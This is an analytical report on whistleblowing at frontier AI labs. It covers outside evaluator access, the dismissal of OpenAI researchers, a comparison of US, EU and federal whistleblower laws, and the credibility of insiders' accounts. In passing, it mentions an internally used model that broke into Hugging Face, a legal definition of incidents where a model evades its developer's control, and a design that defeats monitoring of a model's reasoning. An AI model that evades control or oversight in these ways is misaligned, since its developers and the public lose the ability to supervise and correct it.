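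Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Unlike a bank, which can't choose its regulator, Anthropic chose METR. The evaluators must be independent of Anthropic and can't hold its shares or take its money, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. These rules protect better against bribery than against an assessor's fear of losing access.

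In September Altman promised outside assessors "employee-like access", but the November terms fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the chat system where much of the company's work happens. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

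The scope is limited too. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader. thezvi points out that none of the four will mainly check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the kind that broke into Hugging Face. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Goodfire looks more like a contractor than an auditor.

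Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni recalled that during his last week at OpenAI he watched auditors negotiate with the company over small improvements. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to do this, given Altman's pledge, and nobody had a good answer. The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. OpenAI did not drop METR, but the researchers were right to doubt that it would get employee-like access.

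### Whether staff are now afraid to speak

Dismissals can have a chilling effect, in which people keep quiet because they have seen what happened to someone else. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is well placed to hear from them, but he has a dispute with the company, and the colleagues are anonymous. thezvi observed that people at OpenAI were not commenting on the dismissals. They may be frightened, or may know something about the investigation that they are not free to share.

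Before the dismissals, OpenAI tolerated a lot of open criticism. While he worked there, Balesni wrote publicly that AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. In their letter, the three say that the company used to encourage disagreement but that staff now fear for their jobs. Kokotajlo's complaint to Fortune (2024) was different and concerned what staff could publish.

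Employees can be afraid to talk to outsiders even if OpenAI dismissed the three for good reasons. Suppose an employee with $3 million in unvested equity used to think that talking to an outside assessor carried a 1 percent chance of dismissal, and now thinks the chance is 10 percent. The expected cost of a conversation has risen from $30,000 to $300,000, although no rule has changed. Because OpenAI won't say what the three did wrong, cautious employees have to avoid everything the three might have been dismissed for.

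An anonymous survey by an outside organisation would measure this fear better than the number of hotline reports, which can fall because staff are scared or because there is less to report. The survey would be especially useful if it asked whether people had noticed a problem and kept it to themselves.

The letter asked OpenAI for clear rules, which could reduce the uncertainty. OpenAI's November terms include one clear but discouraging rule. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with the employee. Such an employee therefore can't take a concern to Apollo privately, even if they have already tried a manager and don't trust the hotline.

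## What the law protects

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. If a company fires an employee for telling the authorities that it dumps toxic waste, the employee has a good legal claim. An employee who reports that the company tested a dangerous AI model for a week when the testing needed months may have no claim, because no American law sets a minimum length for such testing. The "Right to Warn" signatories complained about this gap in 2024.

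In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) think it is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee if that person had foreseen the danger of the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government agency. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" even when nobody has broken a law, but only for government employees. Private-sector workers are covered by narrower laws, most of which deal with one kind of wrongdoing.

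Legislators can close the gap by protecting people who report dangers, not just those who report crimes. They can also make good safety practice a legal duty, so that neglecting it becomes a reportable offence. The table compares the main laws and one federal bill on five questions.

| Law | Who is protected | Which concerns count | Who may receive them | Burden of proof | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
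| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Any employee | Suspected breach of a law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Shifts to the company once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment | Damages, and a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's safety rules | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can investigate | Same as section 1102.5 | Court orders and legal fees, while damages are less certain |
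| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, contractors | Suspected lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Managers and public bodies, usually after telling the employer | Employee must show retaliation, and the company can defend itself by showing another reason | Reinstatement, lost pay, punitive damages, a $10,000 penalty |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, plus the state emergency agency | Not specified | No right to sue under the act itself |
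| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants, people who help them | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Internal channels, authorities, and in some cases the public | Company must justify its action | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Staff of listed companies and their contractors | Suspected fraud on investors | Federal agencies, Congress, managers | Much the same as section 1102.5 | Reinstatement, back pay, other losses |
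| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Employees, and probably contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law on AI, substantial and specific dangers | Congress, the Justice Department, managers | Apparently much the same as section 1102.5 | Reinstatement and double back pay |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and puts heavier duties on those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

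These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and make no materially false statements about it. A company that ignores its own framework therefore breaks the law, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports the violation, whether or not they work on safety. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, describes the resulting increase in reportable safety problems as the law's main success.

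AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) also requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days if it materially changes its framework. In April 2025, OpenAI quietly dropped its general requirement to test fine-tuned models. If it did the same today and a court considered the change material, an employee could report the missing justification. But a company can still lawfully lower its standards if it publishes and explains the new ones.

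SB 53 gives much narrower protection to people who report a danger that involves no lawbreaking. It protects only "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

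This definition excludes many of the worries that led former insiders to speak out. Zoë Hitzig feared that advertisers would manipulate ChatGPT's users, and Steven Adler worried about people emotionally dependent on chatbots. Harm to thousands of people in separate chatbot conversations would probably not count as a single incident.

Earlier drafts of the law were broader. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described a bill that protected employees in general if they reported a "critical risk". The San Francisco Public Press compared the drafts and found that early versions also covered contractors and board members, and that legislators narrowed the bill between September 2 and 5, 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom's expert panel had recommended protecting contractors and third parties too.

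It is not publicly known who asked for the changes. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had worried that protected insiders might reveal trade secrets. That September, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed Anthropic as a supporter of the bill, the Chamber of Progress as an opponent, and the trade group TechNet as opposed unless the bill was amended.

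The statute protects employees who warn about a foreseeable risk before it causes harm. They don't have to prove the warning right, since reasonable cause to believe it is enough. The Public Press goes too far when it reports that harm must usually happen before an employee has protection. The confusion seems to come from the list of "critical safety incidents", most of which involve harm, but that list determines which employees are covered and what companies must report.

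An employee who alleges retaliation must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees.

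It is less clear whether the employee can also recover money. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises SB 53 for providing no compensatory or punitive damages and setting no deadline for a claim. LawAI, however, expects whistleblowers to be able to claim damages. This is plausible because SB 53 adds to the remedies in other laws without replacing them, but someone who reported a danger that broke no law may have a harder case than someone who reported a crime. The state's own penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes.

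SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, use it to send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and share the reports with directors every quarter. An employee can use the channel in good faith but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. LawAI notes that nothing explicitly stops a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, so someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry might use the channel correctly and still have no claim if the company identified them and retaliated.

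xAI dismissed Devin Kim more than three months before SB 53 took effect, so his case against the company will not be a straightforward test of the law's protections.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, leaves AI employees to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law for protection, the Public Press reports. Section 740 suits them better than California's specialised law in several ways. It protects workers who reasonably believe something is dangerous, including independent contractors, according to CNYBJ. JD Supra's *Employers Beware* explains that an employee who reasonably suspects lawbreaking is protected even if mistaken. A danger to one person can be enough, without the need for 50 victims.

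The remedies are also clearer. Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments* lists punitive damages, compensation for future lost pay and the right to a jury trial. Employees have two years to sue. They usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger. A researcher in San Francisco generally cannot use section 740 just because people in New York use the model.

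The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, takes most of its wording from California's law. It protects the same kind of covered employee and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, but it leaves out California's rules on the burden of proof, legal fees and court orders, and gives nobody a private right to sue under the act.

The state's general Whistleblower Act partly fills that gap. SB 315, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also amends that act to forbid retaliation for good-faith reports of breaches of the new AI rules, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Since 2025 the general act has also covered good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so an Illinois employee may do better to rely on it than on the specialised AI law. Companies do not have to publish and follow a safety framework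 until 2028, so employees cannot report a company for breaking that duty before then.

### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive also concentrates on breaches of law, but more safety failures count as breaches under European law. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Since August 2, 2026, the Directive has applied to reports of AI Act infringements. Under the Directive, a "breach" can include conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without violating its wording.

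The burden of proof is more favourable to employees than in California. Once they show that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, courts presume retaliation, and the employer must justify what it did. The Directive also protects people who go public because they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or because the authorities failed to act in time. SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure.

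In November 2025 the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, opened an online tool that lets people report AI Act breaches to it anonymously, without telling their employer first. But the Directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it is most useful to someone employed in Dublin or Paris. An OpenAI employee in San Francisco could send a report to the AI Office, but the Directive would probably not help if OpenAI then dismissed them under California law.

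Google DeepMind's London staff are outside the EU too, but they can rely on British law, which protects workers who reasonably believe that somebody's health or safety is likely to be in danger and that reporting it is in the public interest. The danger doesn't have to be illegal.

### Securities law

When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its staff gained protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. A false statement to investors about safety testing might count as fraud, though a dangerous model by itself does not. If the company stated in a prospectus that it tested every model for certain abilities, an employee who reasonably believed it had skipped those tests could report suspected fraud. Employees who suffer retaliation have 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, a deadline that is easy to miss.

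The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers unlisted companies. Employees who face retaliation can recover double back pay, and whistleblowers can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected if their information leads to penalties above $1 million. Since a 2018 Supreme Court decision, however, the act has protected employees from retaliation only if they had already reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission, not just to a manager. The Commission's separate rule against obstructing such reports was the basis for the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's exit contracts.

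### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025, with support from both parties. It would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum of 50 victims. It would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let foreign entities steal AI technology, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

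According to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2025), the bill would let staff warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and they could win back their job and double their lost pay if the company retaliated. Sayidali and colleagues add that companies could not use arbitration agreements signed before a dispute to keep cases out of court.

Legal 500 says the bill covers contractors and gives people six years to file a claim. Sayidali and colleagues instead attribute the coverage of contractors to a June 2026 version. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed that version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

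In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on November 5, and Congress does not appear to have passed it by early December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add restrictions on chip exports to the defence bill, but it is unclear whether the final text will include the whistleblower amendment. If Congress does not pass the protections before its term ends in early January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

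Advocates mostly want the bill passed. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the Senate committee responsible for it. Sayidali and colleagues also want changes, because they think the bill does not yet address all the pressures that keep AI employees quiet. LawAI's model of a good whistleblower law suggests some useful additions. It would protect anyone able to spot a serious risk, including outside evaluators, and anyone who helps a government investigation. It would also give the authorities enough expertise to act on what they hear.

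A separate federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken the state protections. It would replace state frontier-safety laws with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If Congress removed a company's duty under state law to follow its safety framework, employees could no longer report a breach of that duty. Lau and colleagues describe a proposed revision that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

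### Three cases

Suppose a safety tester in San Francisco tells the state attorney general that she thinks her company rushed a launch to beat a competitor, and the company dismisses her. If the company skipped a test that its framework required, she has a strong claim because she reported a suspected breach of SB 53. If it followed the framework, she needs evidence of a catastrophic danger. A complaint that testers had only a week would probably be too vague, but evidence that the model had helped them with a difficult step in making a chemical weapon, and that its filters had failed, might be enough.

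It is unclear how likely the disaster has to be. The definition concerns the size of the possible disaster, so the tester could qualify by reporting a 1 percent chance of an incident that kills 1,000 people, if a court considered 1 percent a "material" risk. She could qualify even though the expected number of deaths is ten, fewer than 50. In New York, she would not have to show that so many people were in danger. If she had posted her worries on X instead of going to the authorities, neither state's whistleblower law would clearly protect her.

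In the second case, a researcher thinks a new design will make it impossible to monitor a model's reasoning, and sends technical details to an outside assessor without permission. OpenAI's critics believe something similar led to the October 2026 dismissals. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill clearly protects this, because a private assessor is not a government authority. The EU Directive might protect it as a public disclosure if the researcher met the strict conditions, but sharing information privately with one organisation doesn't fit that category well.

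If the researcher had first warned a manager, and the warning met SB 53's conditions, the dismissal would be harder to judge. He could argue that the company dismissed him for the warning and used the documents as an excuse. If he showed that the warning contributed to his dismissal, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him for sharing the documents anyway. Records of how it had treated other people who shared similar documents would then be important evidence. SB 53 would not protect the assessor if the company punished it by ending the assessor's access.

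In the third case, a contractor in California warns the company that its security is too weak to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, and the company ends his contract. SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect only employees, but California generally presumes that workers are employees, whatever the company calls them, unless the company can prove otherwise. A contractor who works full-time for one developer may therefore have a good argument that he is protected. His position is less certain if a staffing agency employs him, because the developer might not legally be his employer.

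Even if he were an employee, he would have to connect the weak security to a breach of the company's framework, another law or a catastrophic risk. The EU Directive suits his case better because it covers contractors and the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity. In New York, Section 740 would cover him if he reasonably believed a theft would pose a substantial and specific danger to public safety. If it covers contractors, the federal bill would help him most because it expressly protects reports of security weaknesses.

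### The case for confidentiality

Companies have to keep their secrets from foreign spies as well as from competitors and criminals. A foreign intelligence service could pose as a journalist or research organisation and ask a worried employee for documents. The employee might believe they were helping the public.

Gandhi argued that protecting too many people would increase the number who might use the protections unfairly. That is a stronger reason to limit what employees may publish than to exclude contractors from a confidential channel. A contractor who finds a security hole already knows about it, and telling the attorney general exposes it far less than telling a newspaper.

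Since 2016, federal trade-secrets law has protected people from liability if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. But this immunity doesn't clearly cover reports of dangers that break no law. Congress could extend it to reports of the dangers listed in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act without letting anyone publish a company's secrets.

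California partly protects the information after an employee reports it. Covered employees' reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the attorney general must strongly consider trade secrets and national security before sharing the reports with other officials. But LawAI criticises the state for not guaranteeing confidentiality or anonymity to people who report to the government. Illinois offers another approach to very sensitive material. Auditors will be able to see unredacted documents, but the developer can restrict their note-taking and require them to work on its premises. Government investigators could inspect model designs in the same way, which would reduce the number of copies a spy could steal.

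A secure reporting channel is useful only if the person who receives the report understands it and can act on it. LawAI warns that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a dangerous practice is legal. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more relevant expertise because it tests frontier models. It would probably count as a "federal authority" under SB 53, which does not define the term. However, it cannot order a company to stop a launch.

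## How far the accounts can be trusted

The former insiders who have spoken out are a small and unusual group, but documents, sworn testimony and colleagues who kept their jobs have backed up several of their claims. Someone reading a resignation letter usually has less information for judging it than an official who receives a warning from inside a company.

### Reasons for doubt

People who resign and then criticise their employer are not a random sample of its staff. Suppose 10 percent of employees think their company neglects safety, and they are ten times as likely as the rest to leave and talk about the company in public. About 53 percent of the people who spoke publicly would then hold that view, compared with 10 percent of all employees. Those who stay are a biased sample too, because the unhappiest have left.

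Several important witnesses have a stake in a competitor. Jan Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks after criticising OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati each later founded a rival company. But Sutskever wrote his memo about Sam Altman, and Murati supplied its screenshots, while both still worked at OpenAI and had no other company to promote.

Someone who has lost a job has a reason to prefer an explanation that reflects well on them, and may sincerely believe it. This applies to Leopold Aschenbrenner, Devin Kim and the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026.

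Each witness also saw only part of a company, often for a short time. Jacob Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months. OpenAI hired so rapidly that the engineer Calvin French-Owen was in the top 30 percent of staff by length of service after just over a year there (Willison, 2025). Roughly 70 percent of the staff in mid-2025 had therefore arrived after the disputes of May 2024 and knew about them only second-hand.

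Confidentiality limits the evidence that companies and their former employees make public, but it restricts the former employees more. They may be sued for disclosing secrets that the company can choose to release.

### Reasons for belief

Some critics put their own money at risk, as Daniel Kokotajlo did when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit contract. This is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be mistaken.

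Agreement between witnesses is stronger evidence if they reached their views separately. Suppose an employee is three times as likely to complain about a shortage of computing power if there really is one. Complaints from six people who each judged this for themselves would multiply the odds that the shortage was real by 3^6, or 729. If all six were repeating what their manager had told them, their complaints would multiply the odds only by three. The six people who told Fortune about Superalignment's computing power had all been close to that team's work, so the multiplier for their combined accounts lies somewhere between three and 729.

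People at different companies are less likely to have influenced one another. In March 2024, two months before Leike resigned, the consultancy Gladstone published a study commissioned by the US government that included concerns staff at several frontier labs had shared privately. According to TIME, one employee worried about a "lax approach to safety" at a lab the study did not name. The remarks are anonymous and Gladstone chose which ones to print, but they show that the people who later became famous for such complaints were not the only ones making them.

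Most of the critics do not seem to have sought publicity. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, reviewed six cases in which the person's name is public. It found that these people had raised their concerns internally first, and that the company changed something afterwards in every case. The review could not include people who complained internally, got nowhere and gave up. A company may also change a policy to end bad publicity without accepting that the critic was right.

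People with no wish to help the critics sometimes confirmed their accounts. Microsoft eventually confirmed Kokotajlo's account of the GPT-4 test in India, and two of Anthropic's research leads backed much of Coxon's account while still working at the company.

### Eight claims about what happened

The table uses four grades. A claim is **documented** if records confirm its main point or the company admits it, and **corroborated** if several people with direct knowledge agree but the decisive records are not public. It is **disputed** if the company and its critics contradict each other and outsiders can't tell who is right. An **opinion** is a judgment that the available evidence can't settle.

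| Claim | First source | Strongest independent evidence | Company's answer | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI threatened leavers' vested equity to stop them criticising it | Vox, May 2024 | Contracts and letters that executives had signed | It apologised and dropped the terms | Documented |
| Staff warned OpenAI's executives about poorly monitored tests before the Hugging Face break-in | New York Times, September 2026 | The messages, which the newspaper saw | It takes all security concerns seriously | Documented |
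| Superalignment got far less computing power than OpenAI had promised | Jan Leike, May 2024 | Six people who spoke to Fortune | Altman said OpenAI had more to do, but it published no figures | Corroborated by several people |
| OpenAI shortened safety tests to meet launch dates | Washington Post, July 2024 | METR's statement that it had little time to test o3 | Automation made testing more efficient | Corroborated by several people |
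| Fear of rivals keeps Anthropic's staff building AI that they think could kill everyone | Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Public replies by Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks | A careful company at the front improves the others | Corroborated by several people |
| Sam Altman misled OpenAI's board | The board, November 2023 | Mira Murati's sworn testimony, though she also supplied much of the board's evidence | Altman says he is honest | Disputed |
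| OpenAI dismissed three researchers because of their safety warnings | The researchers, October 2026 | None made public | They broke the company's trust in other ways | Disputed |
| Anthropic has significantly accelerated the AI race | Shaya Zarkesh, November 2026 | No measurement of the effect | It raises safety standards across the industry | Opinion |

The grades apply only to the claims as worded. OpenAI's contracts settle that it made the threat, but not what Altman knew about it.

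The critics' claims about what a company did have held up better than their claims about why. OpenAI, for example, agrees that it dismissed the three researchers and disputes only the reason. Insiders can often see what a company does without having been present when it decided to do it.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

Inside access is less helpful for predicting whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Leike knew how much computing power his team received because he ran the team, but nobody yet has direct experience with a superintelligence. Staff see new models months before the public, which should help them predict what the next model can do but gives them much less of an advantage in predicting how a far more capable system would behave.

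Insiders' estimates of extinction risk vary widely. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote in October 2026 that there was about a 50 percent chance that "we all die" because of AI smarter than people, according to Financial Express. Hubinger put it at more than 10 percent within a decade, a personal view that the newspaper wrongly attributed to Anthropic.

The 2022 survey that Nolan compared with Hubinger's figure shows how much such estimates can depend on the wording of the question. The typical answer was 10 percent when the question asked about a disaster caused by losing control of AI, but 5 percent when it asked about extinction or something similarly severe from AI in general. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster.

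Critics quoted by Financial Express call extinction warnings unscientific because nobody can verify or disprove them. That is largely true of a single estimate. Humanity's survival over the next decade would not show that Hubinger's figure was too high. But a forecaster who makes many smaller predictions can build a record. If someone gives a 10 percent chance to each of 100 unrelated events and 30 of them happen, the forecasts were poor. Kokotajlo, who now publishes detailed predictions about AI progress, is one of the few former insiders whom anyone could judge this way.

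Others suspect the warnings are marketing, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth a lot of money. In 2023 Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on the paper that led to her exit from Google criticized an open letter calling for a pause in AI development for "fearmongering and AI hype". The marketing explanation is more plausible for executives about to sell shares than for Coxon, who left before any of his Anthropic equity had vested. Gebru's position also shows that someone can reject the forecasts and still believe that AI companies punish people for inconvenient research, as she says Google did to her.

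### Favourable and mixed accounts

French-Owen wrote one of the best-known favourable accounts of OpenAI. He worked there from May 2024 to June 2025 and helped build Codex, its coding assistant. He said he did not leave because of "personal drama", according to Entrepreneur's *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI* (2025). In a July 2025 blog post, he called it a misconception that OpenAI lacked commitment to safety. Dataconomy (2025) reports that he saw the company concentrate on practical dangers such as hate speech, self-harm, help with biological weapons and prompt injection (planting instructions that trick a model into misbehaving).

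French-Owen's account is more compatible with the critics' than it first appears. Leike thought OpenAI was doing too little to prepare for future models much smarter than people, and French-Owen also found that the company was mainly working on nearer dangers. Their agreement about where the effort went doesn't settle whether it was the right place. French-Owen's description of a seven-week sprint to produce Codex also supports David Robinson's complaint about the pace of launches.

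French-Owen's account has the same kinds of weakness as the critics'. He worked on a product, arrived in the month OpenAI closed Superalignment, and had probably been there long enough to earn some equity. He is a good witness to what product engineers worried about, but he had little chance to see whether alignment researchers got the computing power they wanted.

Several critics, including Miles Brundage and Zarkesh, also praised their former employers. Rosie Campbell thanked OpenAI for supporting neglected research, including work on whether AI systems might be sentient. This praise makes their criticism more believable, because someone who only wanted to damage a company would have left the praise out.

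Farewell messages can also be too kind. Five months after his friendly farewell post, Brundage accused OpenAI of "rewriting" the history of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, according to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). OpenAI had contrasted its caution over GPT-2 with its present approach, iterative deployment. Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, said the release was an early example of iterative deployment. OpenAI's release of the model in four stages between February and November 2019 supports his account.

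### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies mainly on published documents and companies' own answers, so it provides a partial check on former insiders' accounts. For the July edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for preventing an existential catastrophe. Seven outside experts shared the grading and could choose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades.

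The table shows the results for five companies, with the number of entries each has in this report's list of departures.

| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Governance | Quality of whistleblowing policy, out of 10 | Entries in the list of departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | 5.7 | 3 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | 5.4 | 11 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C- | 5.6 | 2 (both from Google) |
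| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | 4.7 | 0 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | 1.0 | 1 |

The Index supports the former insiders on several points. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported this as a sign that the voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had replaced it. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which fits what two anonymous former employees had told The Verge.

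None of the nine companies received any points for measuring how well its whistleblowing system works. Such measures would include how often people report problems, how long investigations take and how many people suffer retaliation for reporting. Without this data, outsiders can compare the written policies but can't tell whether staff trust them.

The institute admits that it can't verify what companies claim and that its method may undervalue safety culture, which many former insiders complain about most. It also stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before the Hugging Face attack and the dismissals at OpenAI.

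The Index is not completely independent of the critics, either. One of its indicators covers whistleblowing cases and departures over safety, so the same accounts could be counted twice, as testimony and as part of a grade. The panel includes Stuart Russell, who endorsed the "Right to Warn" letter, and Sneha Revanur, whose organisation co-sponsored California's SB 53. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and companies get credit on one indicator for answering its survey. Mistral, the French company that came last, did not answer the survey and told AFP that the framework was unsuited to how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

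The gap between OpenAI and xAI is large enough to hold up despite most of these objections, but the 0.27 gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is not. Seven experts could easily differ by that much, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot check how much they disagreed.

### Surveys and petitions

No frontier developer appears to have published an anonymous survey of whether its staff feel able to raise safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute suggests a standard that at least 70 percent of employees in such a survey should agree that they can do so without fear.

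AIWI has been running its own survey of staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft. It asks what concerns people have, what stops them from speaking and how companies handle reports. Coventry University helped develop the survey, which uses questions about trivial details of the industry to catch impostors. AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published any results.

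The results will have limits even if nobody cheats. People choose whether to take part, so those with complaints may be more likely to respond. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI says it won't rank companies. Frightened employees may not respond at all, so the companies where people are most afraid could have the fewest responses. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI asked the company's staff about internal reporting channels.

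The "Pacing the Frontier" petition had 1,134 signatures on July 28, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of its public list by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic staff accounted for 533, OpenAI staff for 330, Google staff for 191 and Meta staff for 62. Anthropic reported a staff of about 5,300 in a later share filing, so roughly 10 percent of its employees had signed. OpenAI had 3,000 employees in mid-2025, and if it had at least that many when the petition circulated, at most about 11 percent had signed. Jasmine Wang, one of the researchers OpenAI later dismissed, estimated that the eventual total of 1,386 was 8 to 10 percent of all frontier lab staff, according to thezvi. Her estimate implies a workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000.

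These signatures are weak evidence of dissent, because staff at Anthropic and OpenAI could sign without contradicting their bosses. Both companies officially endorsed the petition, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports, and Dario Amodei signed it himself, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Leike and Joshua Achiam, who had testified in OpenAI's defence, both signed, which shows that people can agree about the race even if they hold different views of OpenAI's conduct.

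Signing a smaller letter in February 2026 took more courage. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees supported Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its AI for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to the letter, the Pentagon was pressing their own employers to accept what Anthropic had refused. But the letter was about military contracts, so it can't show how many signers thought their companies were rushing safety tests.

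### Why so many accounts come from OpenAI

Eleven of the 17 entries in the list of departures concern OpenAI. The Index gives little support to the idea that worse conduct at OpenAI explains this. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all scored lower than OpenAI, yet those three companies and the rest of Google account for only three entries. Specific actions at OpenAI do explain some of the accounts. Several people objected at around the same time to the exit contracts and the closure of Superalignment.

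Company size alone explains little about how many people on the list come from each company. In late 2024 OpenAI had about 1,700 employees and Anthropic about 1,000. The list contains six OpenAI employees who left that year and nobody from Anthropic. If each of the six were equally likely to be any employee of the two companies, the chance that all would come from OpenAI would be (1,700/2,700)^6, or about 6 percent. The true chance is higher because several of them worked together and influenced one another. But size can't explain why Google, which is far larger, has only two entries.

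Press attention partly explains which accounts are well known. ChatGPT made OpenAI famous, so a resignation there in 2024 was news when a similar one elsewhere might not have been. Elon Musk's lawsuit then made sworn testimony and internal OpenAI messages public. Other companies may have equally damaging messages that no court has released.

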